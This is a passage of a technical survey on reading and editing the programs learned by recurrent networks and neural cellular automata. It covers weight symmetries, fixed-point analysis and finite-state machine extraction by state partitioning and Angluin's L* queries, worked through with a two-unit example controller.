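# Extracting and Editing the Programs Learned by Recurrent Networks and Neural Cellular Automata

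## What is the program inside a neural controller?

A controller, such as the one in a lift or a washing machine, repeatedly takes in an observation, updates its internal state and outputs an action. A neural controller does this with a neural network. Researchers have trained neural controllers to play video games, steer robots and grow pictures from simulated cells. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. This produces a rule for getting from one state to the next that nobody wrote and few people can read. Since about 1990, computer scientists have tried to convert such rules into a readable form, first as tables of states and lately also as source code. A related aim is to change one behaviour of a trained controller without affecting the rest.

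### Two functions and a loop

Write h for the controller's internal state, x for the observation it has just received and y for its action. Two functions then describe the controller:

h' = f(h, x)

y = g(h, x)

Here f is the transition function, which gives the controller's next internal state, h', from its present state, h, and its input. In a neural network, h is usually called the hidden state. It is a vector, a list of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next as its memory.

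Together with a starting value for h, the functions f and g determine what the controller does in response to any series of observations. Only h changes while the controller runs. We can call f and g a program because an ordinary computer's program also stays fixed while the contents of its working memory change. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) try to express f and g as an actual Python program. Their system searches for formulas for the two functions and inserts them into a template that supplies the loop over the inputs.

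*A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) states that a network's weight matrix is its program. The networks in that paper keep changing their own weights as they run, so the weights that change from step to step count as part of the memory, h, instead of the program. Most controllers have fixed weights, so their program and memory are easy to separate.

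A network that feeds its hidden state back into itself in this way is a recurrent network. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of h and x, applies a fixed nonlinear function and overwrites the old state. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a memory cell with gates that control how much old content it keeps, how much new content it takes in and how much it passes on (*Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, 2014). The h in the formulas then has to include the memory cell. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell. It uses a single update gate to blend the old state with a newly computed candidate, and *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares this gate to a mixing valve.

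A finite-state machine is a program with a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. It has the same two functions as the network, but it looks up their values instead of calculating them. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) uses the same name, "transition function", and the same letter for both the update of a recurrent network and the table of the machine derived from it.

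Michaud and colleagues argue that when the inputs are discrete, a trained recurrent network already is a finite-state machine, because its hidden states form a finite set. This holds for inputs of limited length. For inputs of unlimited length, it depends on whether the hidden states ever start to repeat. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed a network through training and found a stage at which its states formed a complete tree, branching with every further input symbol. The number of states became finite only later, when enough branches had merged.

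How much a finite table can do as a program depends largely on what surrounds it. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, put a finite controller on an unlimited grid of symbols. It reads the symbol in its cell, writes one there and moves. Its moves determine what it reads next, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop. One of their hand-designed controllers has 15 states and can simulate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, from a description on the grid. This set-up contains two programs, and reading the controller would recover only the interpreter, because the program it interprets is on the grid.

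### A controller that acts on every second signal

Suppose a controller receives a 1 when a signal arrives and a 0 when none does, and must act on every second signal. As a finite-state machine, it needs two states, waiting and armed. Each signal switches the state, and the controller acts if it was armed when the signal arrived.

| State | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | stay waiting, no action | go to armed, no action |
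| Armed | stay armed, no action | go to waiting, act |

A recurrent network with two units, u and v, can do the same:

u' = max(0, u + v − x)

v' = max(0, x − u − v)

y = max(0, u + v + x − 1)

The output y depends on the old values of u and v, and y = 1 means the controller acts. The function max(0, ·), which turns negative numbers into zero, is the ReLU, one of the most common nonlinear functions in neural networks. As an example, the controller starts at u = 0 and v = 0 and receives the sequence 1, 0, 1.

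| Step | Old (u, v) | Input x | New (u, v) | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0), waiting | 1 | (0, 1), armed | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1), armed | 0 | (1, 0), armed | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 0), armed | 1 | (0, 0), waiting | 1 |

The network correctly acts at the third step, on the second signal, but the single state "armed" has appeared as two different vectors. Unit v records a signal that arrives while the network is waiting, and if the next step brings no signal, the record moves to unit u. The two vectors are interchangeable because an input of 0 takes either one to (1, 0), and an input of 1 takes either one to (0, 0) and produces an action. The controller's memory is the sum u + v, not the value of either unit alone.

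Trained networks show the same duplication on a larger scale. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network of 100 ReLU units on streaming parity, where the correct output is 1 whenever the number of ones so far is odd. The smallest machine for this task has two states and the same switch as the table above, with a different output. The training data contained all sequences up to length 10. The machine they derived from the network had far more states, but a standard algorithm for merging equivalent states reduced it to two. So a count of distinct vectors can greatly overstate how much a controller keeps track of.

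The number of states also depends on the convention for assigning outputs. In the table, the action depends on both the state and the input. Koul and colleagues use Moore machines, in which each state has one action. A Moore machine for the same behaviour needs a third state, "just acted", because the waiting state cannot have two different outputs.

For this controller, the table and the network agree exactly as long as every input is 0 or 1, but the network also accepts inputs that the table does not list. If the waiting network receives a half-strength signal, x = 0.5, it moves to (0, 0.5), which is neither waiting nor armed. Michaud and colleagues call the network version of a machine "fuzzy and continuous" and the program version "precise and discrete". Any claim that a machine matches a network should therefore state the range of inputs it covers.

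### Neural cellular automata

In a recurrent network one rule updates one state vector. A neural cellular automaton (NCA) is a grid of cells that all update their state vectors with the same small neural network, each seeing only its neighbours. Older cellular automata, such as Conway's Game of Life, give each cell a few discrete states and a rule that somebody designed by hand. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network?*, credit Mordvintsev and colleagues with putting a trained network in place of that rule in 2020. Most NCAs also let the cell states vary continuously. The update is

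x' = x + f(neighbourhood)

where x now stands for the state of one cell, as it often does in work on NCAs, and no longer for an observation. The network computes an increment, which the cell adds to what it already has.

*Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis* describes the original design and includes code. Each cell's state has 16 numbers, or channels. Three are its visible colour, and a fourth, alpha, marks living tissue. At every step, the program resets a cell to zero if no alpha value in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood is above 0.1. The other 12 are hidden channels with no preset meaning, which training can turn into memory or messages between cells. Each cell's network receives 48 numbers: the cell's 16 values and estimates of how each value changes horizontally and vertically across the neighbourhood. These pass through a layer of 128 units, and the network outputs 16 increments, one for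 each channel. The network has about 8,000 weights.

The design also has a random update mask. At each step, every cell randomly draws a value m, which is 0 or 1, and its update becomes x' = x + m · f(neighbourhood). During training, m is 1 with probability one half, so the cells update without a common clock. The mask can also stay on after training, as it does in *On Growth and Form, and Function* (2026). *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) makes the probability an adjustable setting called the update rate, and reports qualitatively similar results when every channel draws its own mask.

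An NCA fits the scheme of f and g in two ways. We can treat each cell as a small controller that observes the states of its neighbours, or the whole grid as a single controller. In the second case, the hidden state of a 64 × 64 grid is 65,536 numbers, and the output function only selects the visible channels. The learned rule is the same small network either way. A grid that grows a picture from one seed cell needs no outside observations. When a task does supply outside information, Spitznagel and Keuper put it in separate condition channels, which the cells read along with their own state.

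Because of the mask, the same grid can go to different next states, so the grid's transition function gives probabilities. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) gives the general form, the probability of each next state and action given the present state and perception, and argues that this form can express every possible behaviour of an agent. In an NCA the randomness comes only from the mask, so the learned network f is deterministic and one can study it by itself.

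### The controller's own rule and its model of the surroundings

Papers on agents also use "transition function" for a rule outside the controller, which determines how the environment changes in response to actions. A controller's representation of that rule is its environment model, more commonly called its world model. The every-second-signal controller has a complete transition function of its own but no environment model, because nothing in u or v carries information about when the next signal will come.

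Some designs build the environment model as a separate part. *On Learning to Think* (2015) describes pairs of networks, dating back to 1990, in which a model M learns to predict the next inputs of a controller C from earlier inputs and actions. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) likewise divides its agents into a large recurrent world model and a small controller, so its "controller" is only part of a controller in the wider sense defined above. As *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains, the recurrent hidden state is in the world model, and the small controller reads it together with an encoding of the current observation. The same large network therefore updates the agent's memory and predicts what the agent will observe next. Decoding the update would show how the agent remembers, but finding out what it expects would also require decoding the prediction.

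Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use "transition function" only for the environment, where it means the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s'. They define a world model as any estimate of these probabilities with a bounded error, and prove that one can compute such an estimate from the choices of any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals. The method gives the agent a goal with two incompatible branches. One branch requires it to take action a in state s N times and land in s' at most k times, while the other requires more than k landings. The branches start with different moves, so the agent's first move shows which one it has chosen. As k increases, the agent switches branches when k is near the expected number of landings, so dividing the value of k at the switch by N gives an estimate of P.

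If the agent handles goals of up to n successive sub-goals, and its success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

This comes to about 0.07 for P = 0.5, n = 101 and a perfect agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, for which the estimate is worse, and to environments the agent only partly observes.

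These are strong results about environment models, but they don't reveal the controller's own program. The procedure never inspects h or f, so two agents with the same policy would yield the same estimate even if their internal machinery were entirely different. The theorem also doesn't apply to the every-second-signal controller, which takes no goals.

### What reading and editing should allow

A reader of a controller's program should be able to predict what the controller will do without running it. For the every-second-signal controller, the reader only needs to count signals, because the controller is armed after an odd number of them, whatever the gaps between them. The reader should also be able to use the program to explain a particular action. For example, the controller acted at step 3 because a signal arrived while it was armed, and it was armed because of the signal at step 1.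 The weights and the values of u and v lead to the same answer, but only for a reader who has worked out that the sum of u and v is what matters.

Checking requires more, because the guarantee must cover all inputs. For example, the table proves that the controller never acts on two successive signals, since every action leads to the waiting state and no signal that arrives in the waiting state triggers an action. Tests could not prove this, even if they found no counterexample. Papazov and colleagues cite the Neural GPU, a network that did binary arithmetic correctly on random numbers 100 times longer than those in its training. Later tests found that it failed on numbers with long carries and on symmetric inputs. Michaud and colleagues want code partly because a program that matches the network is easier to verify.

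An edit is a deliberate change to one behaviour that is meant to leave the others unchanged. Suppose the controller should skip the first signal and act on every later one. This changes one entry in the table, so that an armed controller that receives a signal acts and stays armed. In the network, the edit happens to require changing only one weight. Removing x from the formula for u gives u' = max(0, u + v), and the other three entries still hold for inputs of 0 and 1.

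To find that weight, an engineer has to know both forms of "armed". An engineer who knew only the vector (1, 0), and changed only what follows from it, would get a controller that stays armed when there is a pause between the first two signals but returns to waiting when they arrive back to back.

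## Why is a controller hard to read when every weight is visible?

The every-second-signal network has nine weights and one constant, all in plain view, and an engineer can still edit it wrongly. A programmer would write the same controller in a few lines:

```
armed = False
for signal in signals:
    act = signal and armed
    if signal:
        armed = not armed
```

The name "armed" indicates what the variable is for, and only one line inside the loop changes it. In longer programs, modules and comments also help the reader. Training provides no such aids. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, point out that training algorithms specify what function a network should perform, but not how. Technion's *Reverse engineering trained networks* gives the example of phones that translate between languages, even though the engineers who programmed them typically do not know how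 the translation happens.

Six obstacles lie between the weights and a description like the code above.

### Many weight settings, one behaviour

The same rule can have many sets of weights. To see this, replace unit v with a unit w whose activity is always three times as large. The weights into the unit then have to grow by a factor of 3, and the weights out of it have to shrink by the same factor. The unit's weight to itself belongs to both groups, so it stays at −1:

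u' = max(0, u + w/3 − x)

w' = max(0, 3x − 3u − w)

y = max(0, u + w/3 + x − 1)

Four of the nine weights are now different. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, the state passes through (0, 3), (1, 0) and (0, 0), but the outputs are still 0, 0 and 1. The two networks also agree on every other input sequence, because max(0, 3z) = 3 · max(0, z). Any positive factor would work.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys transformations that change a network's weights but leave its function unchanged. ReLU units can be rescaled by any positive factor, and units that use tanh, an S-shaped function, can have their signs flipped. Units of the same type can also be swapped along with their weights, and 100 units can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways.

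Rescaling and reordering are special cases of a change of basis. Take any invertible matrix A and describe the hidden state by k = Ah instead of h. The controller becomes

k' = A f(A⁻¹k, x)

y = g(A⁻¹k, x)

and gives the same outputs if it starts from the correspondingly transformed state. For a hidden state of 64 numbers, A has 4,096 entries to choose. If f is affine, meaning f(h, x) = Wh + Vx + b, the new rule has the same form. Michaud and colleagues give the new weights as AWA⁻¹, AV and Ab, and the matrix U through which the output function reads the state becomes UA⁻¹. With ReLU units, most choices of A produce a rule that is no longer a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, but it is still the same program.

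A good choice of A can make the program easier to read. For the every-second-signal network, let s = u + v and d = u − v. The three formulas become

s' = |s − x|

d' = s − x

y = max(0, s + x − 1)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on d, so we can drop d. The remaining update computes the distance between s and the input.

This ambiguity would disappear if every controller came in a standard form. Michaud and colleagues argue that trained weights look random because starting from random weights amounts to choosing at random among equivalent networks. Their program, MIPS, automatically looks for the simplest of these networks. Designers can also prevent some of the ambiguity by using architectures in which fewer weight settings represent the same function, such as those discussed in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026). For example, if every unit has its own pattern of missing connections,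 the units can no longer be swapped.

A standard form does not help when networks do the same task in different ways. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a linear network that receives a pulse and has to output the pulse's size after a fixed delay. A network of 100 units has 10,200 weights, and the task imposes a single equation on them. One solution stores the pulse in a single slowly fading pattern of activity. Another passes it along a chain of patterns, amplifying it on the way, so that it reaches the output at the right time. A change of basis replaces the recurrent matrix W with AWA⁻¹, which has the same rank. Since W has rank 1 in the first solution and a much higher rank in the second, no change of basis can turn one into the other.

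Training also produces such differences. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, stopping each at the same error threshold for its task. On harder tasks, the networks' internal dynamics were more alike but their weights differed more. The weight comparison accounted for reordered units but not for flipped signs, which can also leave a tanh network's behaviour unchanged, so some of the measured difference may not be meaningful. Larger networks were more alike in their weights, dynamics and errors on longer trials, as were networks trained with regularisation (penalties that favour simpler weights).

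### Variables without names

Even in the best basis, a quantity such as s has no label. In the original weights, it is also spread over two units, so an engineer has to find it first.

A common remedy is to find the hidden state's principal components, the directions in which it varies most. In the every-second-signal network, this would pick out the wrong direction. If each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the state has twice as much variance along u − v as along u + v, but its component along u − v has no effect on any later state or action.

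Qian and Pehlevan find a similar mismatch in larger networks, which they trained to do the delay task with as little total activity as possible. The patterns that accounted for most of the activity were not the ones that most influenced the output. They measured each pattern's influence by calculating how much a small push to the state along that pattern would change the output at the end of the delay. The same test works for the every-second-signal network, where a push along u + v can change the next action but a push along u − v changes nothing.

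Such a test identifies a variable that matters, but a person still has to name it. One way to do this is to guess a quantity, such as speed or the number of signals so far, and check whether it can be calculated from the hidden state. This finds only quantities that somebody thought of. Source code avoids the problem because the programmer had the quantities in mind when writing it.

### A table with 2²⁰⁴⁸ states

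A network running on a real computer can in principle be described without its weights, by a table listing every state and what follows it, because each number in the hidden state has a limited number of digits. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that B bits of internal state allow at most 2^B configurations. Any such network is therefore a finite-state machine, and with fixed input its states must eventually repeat.

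The table is too large to be a useful description. A hidden state of 64 32-bit numbers has 2,048 bits, so it can take up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ values, or about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶. A computer listing a billion states per second since the Big Bang would have listed about 4 × 10²⁶ by now. A 64 × 64 NCA grid with 16 channels has 1,024 times as many bits as this hidden state.

This figure is an upper limit. A controller may reach only a tiny fraction of these states, and many of those may be interchangeable, as the two forms of "armed" are. Merging them can produce a usable table for some tasks but not others. Suppose a controller reads a string of n bits and then must check whether a second string matches. After the first string, it must be in a different state for each of the 2ⁿ possibilities, or it would confuse two of them. For n = 20, this is more than a million states, although the code for the comparison takes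 a line or two. Zubić and colleagues prove that a single controller of constant size can solve their comparison task for every n if it has an external tape to write on. Even the smallest table for tasks like this is too long to read, so a reader needs a formula or a program with its own variables.

### Memory that has no separate states

Some controllers have to remember a continuous quantity, such as an angle or a speed, so a table of their states would need arbitrary cut-offs between one state and the next. Researchers usually treat such a network as a dynamical system and study how its state changes when the input stays constant.

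The basic concept is the fixed point, a state h\* that the rule leaves unchanged, so that f(h\*, x) = h\*. Near a fixed point, the rule is approximately linear:

f(h\* + δ, x) ≈ h\* + Jδ

Here δ is a small deviation and J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of f's partial derivatives at h\*. Each eigenvalue of J gives the factor by which a deviation in one direction grows or shrinks at each step. If all eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value, nearby states move towards the point, which makes it an attractor. A saddle attracts nearby states along some directions and repels them along others.

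A deviation neither grows nor shrinks if its eigenvalue is 1. For example, with no signal, the every-second-signal network turns any state (u, v) into (u + v, 0), so every state (a, 0) with a ≥ 0 is a fixed point. The eigenvalue is 1 along this line and 0 along the direction (1, −1), so a deviation along the line persists, while one along (1, −1) vanishes in one step. Such a line of fixed points is called a line attractor. The network could store 0.37 as easily as 0 or 1, and the two states in its table are the points on the line that it reaches with inputs of 0 and 1.

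Sussillo and Barak introduced a general way to find such structures in trained networks. They define a function q, half the squared speed at which the state moves, and search for its local minima, starting from states that the network visits in normal use. A state is a fixed point if q is zero and a slow point if q is small but not zero. They argue that linearisation is also useful at slow points, provided that the linear term outweighs both the remaining drift and the curvature.

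One of Sussillo and Barak's networks had 1,000 units and had to remember three independent bits, each set by input pulses. Their search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. As Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the strength of a pulse, the state came closer to a saddle and finally crossed to the next attractor. This network does have natural states, the eight attractors, and the saddles show how strong an input must be to switch between them.

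Another network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses, which could have any size. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, where the network stored the two numbers, rather than separate attractors for different values. The sheet was only an approximate attractor, so the stored values drifted when the network ran for 1,000 seconds. The drift hardly mattered in a normal trial, which took about 30 seconds.

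Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, criticise this method because the researcher has to choose how slow a slow point must be. They also consider linear approximations valid only around true fixed points, in regions too small to contain a second fixed point or a cycle. The method also has a theoretical gap for line attractors, because the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which justifies linearisation, doesn't cover points with an eigenvalue of exactly 1. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) notes that this gap has not seemed a major problem in practice.

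Marraffa and colleagues look for a low-dimensional curve or surface that attracts the network's states, and fit an equation for the movement along it. They applied this to a well-known network of 100 units that receives two sensory signals and must report the sign of whichever one a context cue selects. Earlier work had explained it with a line attractor. They found that without a sensory signal, the state moves slowly along a curve towards a single stable point. With a signal, the curve has two stable points, one for each choice, and an unstable point between them whose position depends on the signal. A fifth-degree polynomial in one variable was enough to reproduce the network's decisions.

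If the signal stopped, a true line attractor would hold its position indefinitely, but the curve would let it decay. This could determine whether a controller that has to wait still retains its earlier input.

Both methods rely on the network having a manageable number of such structures. Chaotic networks, where tiny differences keep growing, have a huge number of fixed points, according to *How high dimensional neural dynamics are confined in phase space* (2024). A list of them would be no easier to read than the weights.

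### Reading the hidden state as a co-state

Fixed points describe how a memory behaves, but not what its numbers mean for control. In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) propose interpreting those numbers using optimal control theory.

Let z be some quantity in the controller's surroundings, such as the height of a drone, and let V(z) be the lowest cost that the controller can still achieve from there. The co-state λ is the slope of V, or how fast the future cost rises as z rises. Suppose an action of size a costs ½ra² and changes z at the rate ba. The best action minimises ½ra² + λba, which gives

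a = −bλ/r

If the controller knows λ, r and b, it can choose the best action without knowing everything about its surroundings. When there are several quantities, λ is a list with one number for each. Leeftink and colleagues prove that a recurrent controller whose hidden state enters its own update linearly can store exactly this list, in some basis, if its weights match the control problem and it observes the full state of its surroundings. Many state-space models, a modern family of recurrent networks, have this linear form. The LSTM and GRU don't, because their gates depend nonlinearly on the hidden state.

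Leeftink and colleagues tested whether training produces such a memory. They trained controllers with 64 hidden numbers to stabilise a simulated oscillating system that the controllers could only partly observe, then used linear regression to predict the optimal co-state from the hidden state. As a baseline, they predicted the co-state from the system's true state, which explained 87% of the co-state's variation. A hidden state that tracked the system perfectly but did nothing more would do equally well. Of six network types trained only on reward, just S6, a state-space model, clearly exceeded its baseline. The GRU roughly matched its baseline, and the LSTM fell well below.

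When training also rewarded hidden states from which the co-state was easy to calculate, the explained variation rose to 95% for the GRU and 93% for the LSTM, and five of the six types were now clearly above their baselines. This objective also improved performance on two simulated humanoid robots. The co-state therefore looks more promising as a way to train readable controllers than as an explanation of existing ones, although a linear regression could still miss a co-state that a network stores in a nonlinear form.

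### Small errors grow with repetition

A controller applies f at every step, so a reader who gets f slightly wrong repeats the mistake thousands of times. Suppose the reader's version is off by at most ε per step, and f stretches the difference between two states by at most a factor L. After n steps, the predicted state can be off by as much as

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

For ε = 0.001 and n = 100, this bound is 0.01 if L = 0.9, 0.1 if L = 1, and about 138 if L = 1.1. These are worst cases, but they show that we can't judge accuracy over many steps from the accuracy of a single step unless we also know how much f shrinks or grows differences between states.

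In the every-second-signal network, for example, the weights that carry s through a pause are exactly 1. An engineer who reads them as 0.99 would predict that the memory of the first signal fades by 1% per step, falling below one half after 69 steps and almost to zero after a few hundred. The real network would still be armed at that point. Tests with pauses of up to 10 steps would reveal little of this difference.

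Errors in the weights have the same effect. When Sussillo and Barak added random noise to the weights of their averaging network, the output mainly drifted. Qian and Pehlevan found that networks optimised for low activity were the most sensitive to noise in their state, because they work by amplification.

Small errors matter much less when memory is discrete. In the three-bit network, a small deviation shrinks as the state returns to its attractor, so a reader who knows which attractor comes next can ignore it. For continuous memory, the best safeguard is to run the extracted rule on its own for as long as the controller would run and compare the final results.

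### The controller and its surroundings

Even a perfect reading of f and g may not be enough to predict what a controller will achieve. Take a controller that has no memory and pushes an object back towards a target with a force of 0.1 times its distance from it. If each push directly moves the object by that amount, the distance shrinks by 10% per step. If the push changes the object's velocity instead, the object overshoots and swings back and forth. With position p and velocity v, the rules are

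p' = p + v

v' = v − 0.1p

and each swing is larger than the last, growing by about 5% per step and almost elevenfold over 50 steps. The controller's program is the same in both cases, and its description, "push towards the target", sounds sensible in both.

Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained recurrent networks on the second version of this problem, in which the networks could observe the position but not the velocity. Early in training, the networks learned the simple rule above, which was unstable. They became stable only after they had learned to infer the velocity from past positions. To tell whether a controller was stable, Ger and Barak had to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix that combined its weights with the laws of motion, because the eigenvalues of the network alone were not sufficient.

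In one experiment, a second network was trained to imitate a successful controller's outputs on random inputs. At one stage of training, its imitation improved while its performance in the control loop became drastically worse. Its performance later recovered, although the imitation improved only slightly more. An extracted program could have the same problem, so a high score on recorded inputs does not show that it would control anything well.

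The remedy is to describe the controller's environment as well. When both are finite-state machines, the combined system has one state for each pair of a controller state and an environment state. Zubić and colleagues use this construction for a controller and a tool with finite memory. For a robot, however, the environment may be harder to describe than the controller.

### Do the difficulties belong to the tools?

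One objection is that networks only seem unreadable because the available tools are poor. The decision network supports this view, since Marraffa and colleagues used a better tool to reduce it to one equation without changing its behaviour. Weight symmetries also affect only how a network is described, and the every-second-signal network could be written as a one-line rule once it was described with the right variables.

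But readability also varies when the tool stays the same. Leeftink and colleagues used the same regression throughout, and how much it recovered depended on the network type and the training objective. Huang and colleagues used the same measures for all networks within a task, and found that network size and regularisation changed how much the solutions differed. According to *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks with identical training settings can arrive at qualitatively different solutions. A better tool might make each of them readable, but the analysis would have to be repeated for every new network.

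The obstacles of size, repetition and feedback also arise in ordinary software. A program with 2,048 bits of memory has just as many possible states, a weather simulation accumulates rounding errors, and a thermostat's code does not by itself determine the temperature of the room. Programmers cope partly because they know what each variable is for. No tool could recover those purposes from f alone, since the same two-state switch that represents "armed" in one controller represents "odd" in a network that checks parity.

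## How is a finite-state machine extracted from a recurrent network?

Two hidden vectors represent the same state if no sequence of later inputs can make the network's outputs differ. The two forms of "armed" meet this standard definition from automata theory. An extraction method cannot apply the definition directly because there are infinitely many possible input sequences, so it has to use a substitute, such as assuming that nearby vectors are equivalent or testing a limited set of sequences.

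Most research on extraction uses networks that read a string of symbols and then accept or reject it. The set of strings that a network accepts is its language, and a language is regular if some finite-state machine accepts exactly the same strings.

### Partitioning the hidden states

The oldest approach divides the space of hidden vectors into regions and treats each region as a state. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces it to work by Giles and colleagues in 1991. It requires access to the hidden vectors and a finite list of input symbols. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, describes the pattern that most versions follow:

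1. Run the network on many strings and collect its hidden vectors.
2. Divide the vectors into regions.
3. For each region and input symbol, record the output and the region that the network enters next.
4. Minimise the resulting table by merging states with the same behaviour.

With inputs of 0 and 1, the every-second-signal network only ever visits three vectors. A grid that cuts the range of each unit at 0.5 puts each vector in its own cell, and step 3 produces this table:

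| State | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | go to (0, 0), no action | go to (0, 1), no action |
| (0, 1) | go to (1, 0), no action | go to (0, 0), act |
| (1, 0) | go to (1, 0), no action | go to (0, 0), act |

Minimisation first groups states that have the same outputs, which separates (0, 0) from the other two. It then splits any group whose members go to different groups after the same input. The rows for (0, 1) and (1, 0) are identical, so they stay together, which gives the two-state machine with "waiting" and "armed".

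Even for this network, it is easy to choose the wrong regions. Suppose an engineer knows that the machine has two states and uses k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors around k centres, with k = 2. The two forms of "armed" are √2 apart, but (0, 0) is only 1 away from each. If 0 and 1 are equally likely inputs, the best clustering puts "waiting" together with one form of "armed". The vectors in this mixed cluster can then have different transitions for the same input. A common remedy is to record the most frequent transition, but here that gives the wrong machine. If the cluster contains (0, 0) and (0, 1), the machine never acts. If it contains (0, 0) and (1, 0), the machine acts only when two signals arrive in a row.

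The method works with k = 3. According to Marzouk, the general rule is to use more clusters than the machine is likely to need and let minimisation remove the extra ones.

In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, forming a grid of cells. Their method starts from the network's initial state and explores outwards, creating a machine state for each cell it reaches. The first vector to reach a cell determines the transitions for the whole cell. This avoids conflicting transitions only because the method never examines the other vectors in the cell.

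For a network with n units, the grid has qⁿ cells, so 50 units with q = 2 give about 10¹⁵ cells. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this grid on networks whose target languages needed at most ten states. After 1,000 seconds, the method had not completed a table. Its partial machines often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost no strings of length 1,000. They were often more than 99% accurate on the strings they covered, but this may only mean that nearly every vector was in its own cell.

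### Learning from queries

Angluin's L\* algorithm (1987) can learn a finite-state machine without using any hidden vectors. It needs answers to two kinds of question: whether a given string is in the language (a membership query) and whether a proposed machine is correct (an equivalence query). If the machine is incorrect, the answer must include a counterexample. Weiss and colleagues used a trained network to answer both kinds of question.

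L\* keeps an observation table whose rows are labeled with strings and whose columns are labeled with continuations. Each entry records whether the network accepts the row's string followed by the column's continuation. If two rows have different entries, their strings must lead to different states.

To apply this to the every-second-signal network, let a string count as accepted if the network acts at its last step. The table starts with the empty string as its only row and the empty continuation as its only column. Neither 0 nor 1 alone triggers an action, so L\* proposes a one-state machine that never acts. The string 11 is a counterexample. L\* adds the continuation 1 as a column, and further membership queries lead to this table:

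| String so far | No continuation | Continuation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| empty | no action | no action |
| 1 | no action | act |
| 11 | act | no action |

L\* also extends each of these strings by one symbol and compares the new rows with the old ones. The string 10 has the same row as 1, so a pause leaves the controller armed. Similarly, 110 has the same row as the empty string, and 111 has the same row as 1. Every extension matches an existing row, so L\* proposes a machine with three states: "waiting", "armed" and "just acted". This is the correct Moore machine, with one output per state. The two forms of "armed" are not separate states in it because L\* compares only behaviour.

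A membership query takes one run of the network, but equivalence queries are much harder to answer. If we knew that the network behaved like a machine with at most k states, it would be enough to compare it with a proposed machine of that size on all strings up to length 2k. For k = 20 and two symbols, that is more than two trillion strings, and k is usually unknown. Random testing takes less computation but can easily miss rare disagreements.

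Weiss and colleagues therefore compare the L\* machine with a second approximation, called an abstraction, which they build by partitioning the hidden states. The abstraction starts with a single region. Their program feeds the same strings to both machines until two strings, w₁ and w₂, lead to the same region of the abstraction but to different states of the L\* machine. Because the L\* machine is minimal, there must be some continuation s after which it treats w₁s and w₂s differently, while the abstraction has to treat them alike. At least one of the two machines is wrong, so the program runs both strings through the network:

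- If the L\* machine is wrong about either string, L\* receives that string as a counterexample.
- If the L\* machine is right about both, the region is too coarse, and the program splits it.

For most splits, the program trains a small classifier to separate the conflicting vectors, which adds one region. The first split cuts the space into many regions, along up to ten dimensions at once, because otherwise the search could stop too early at a very small machine. The search ends when the two machines agree or time runs out.

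Using the partition this way is safer than reading the machine directly from it. A bad region can slow the search down, but it cannot create a false counterexample, and every state in the final L\* machine is justified by inputs to the network. However, the two machines can agree with each other and still both differ from the network. Weiss and colleagues tested the method on 54 networks trained on randomly generated languages. It extracted exactly the target language from 36 of them, but for one it stopped at a two-state machine that matched the network poorly.

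They also trained networks on a language that isn't regular, strings with balanced parentheses. Each machine that L\* proposed could handle parentheses up to some depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. Within 400 seconds, the method reached depth 8 for both networks, compared with depths 2 and 3 when the counterexamples came from random strings. For one network, it also found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, although the network had made no errors on its more than 44,000 training strings.

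L\* struggles with networks that have learned something more complicated than intended, because it treats every irregularity as part of the language. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but the method soon found that the network also accepted "25.net". The method never found a usable machine, and one proposal with 134 states did little better than guessing on the training strings. The failed extraction still exposed errors that the test set had missed.

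### Merging the states of a prefix tree

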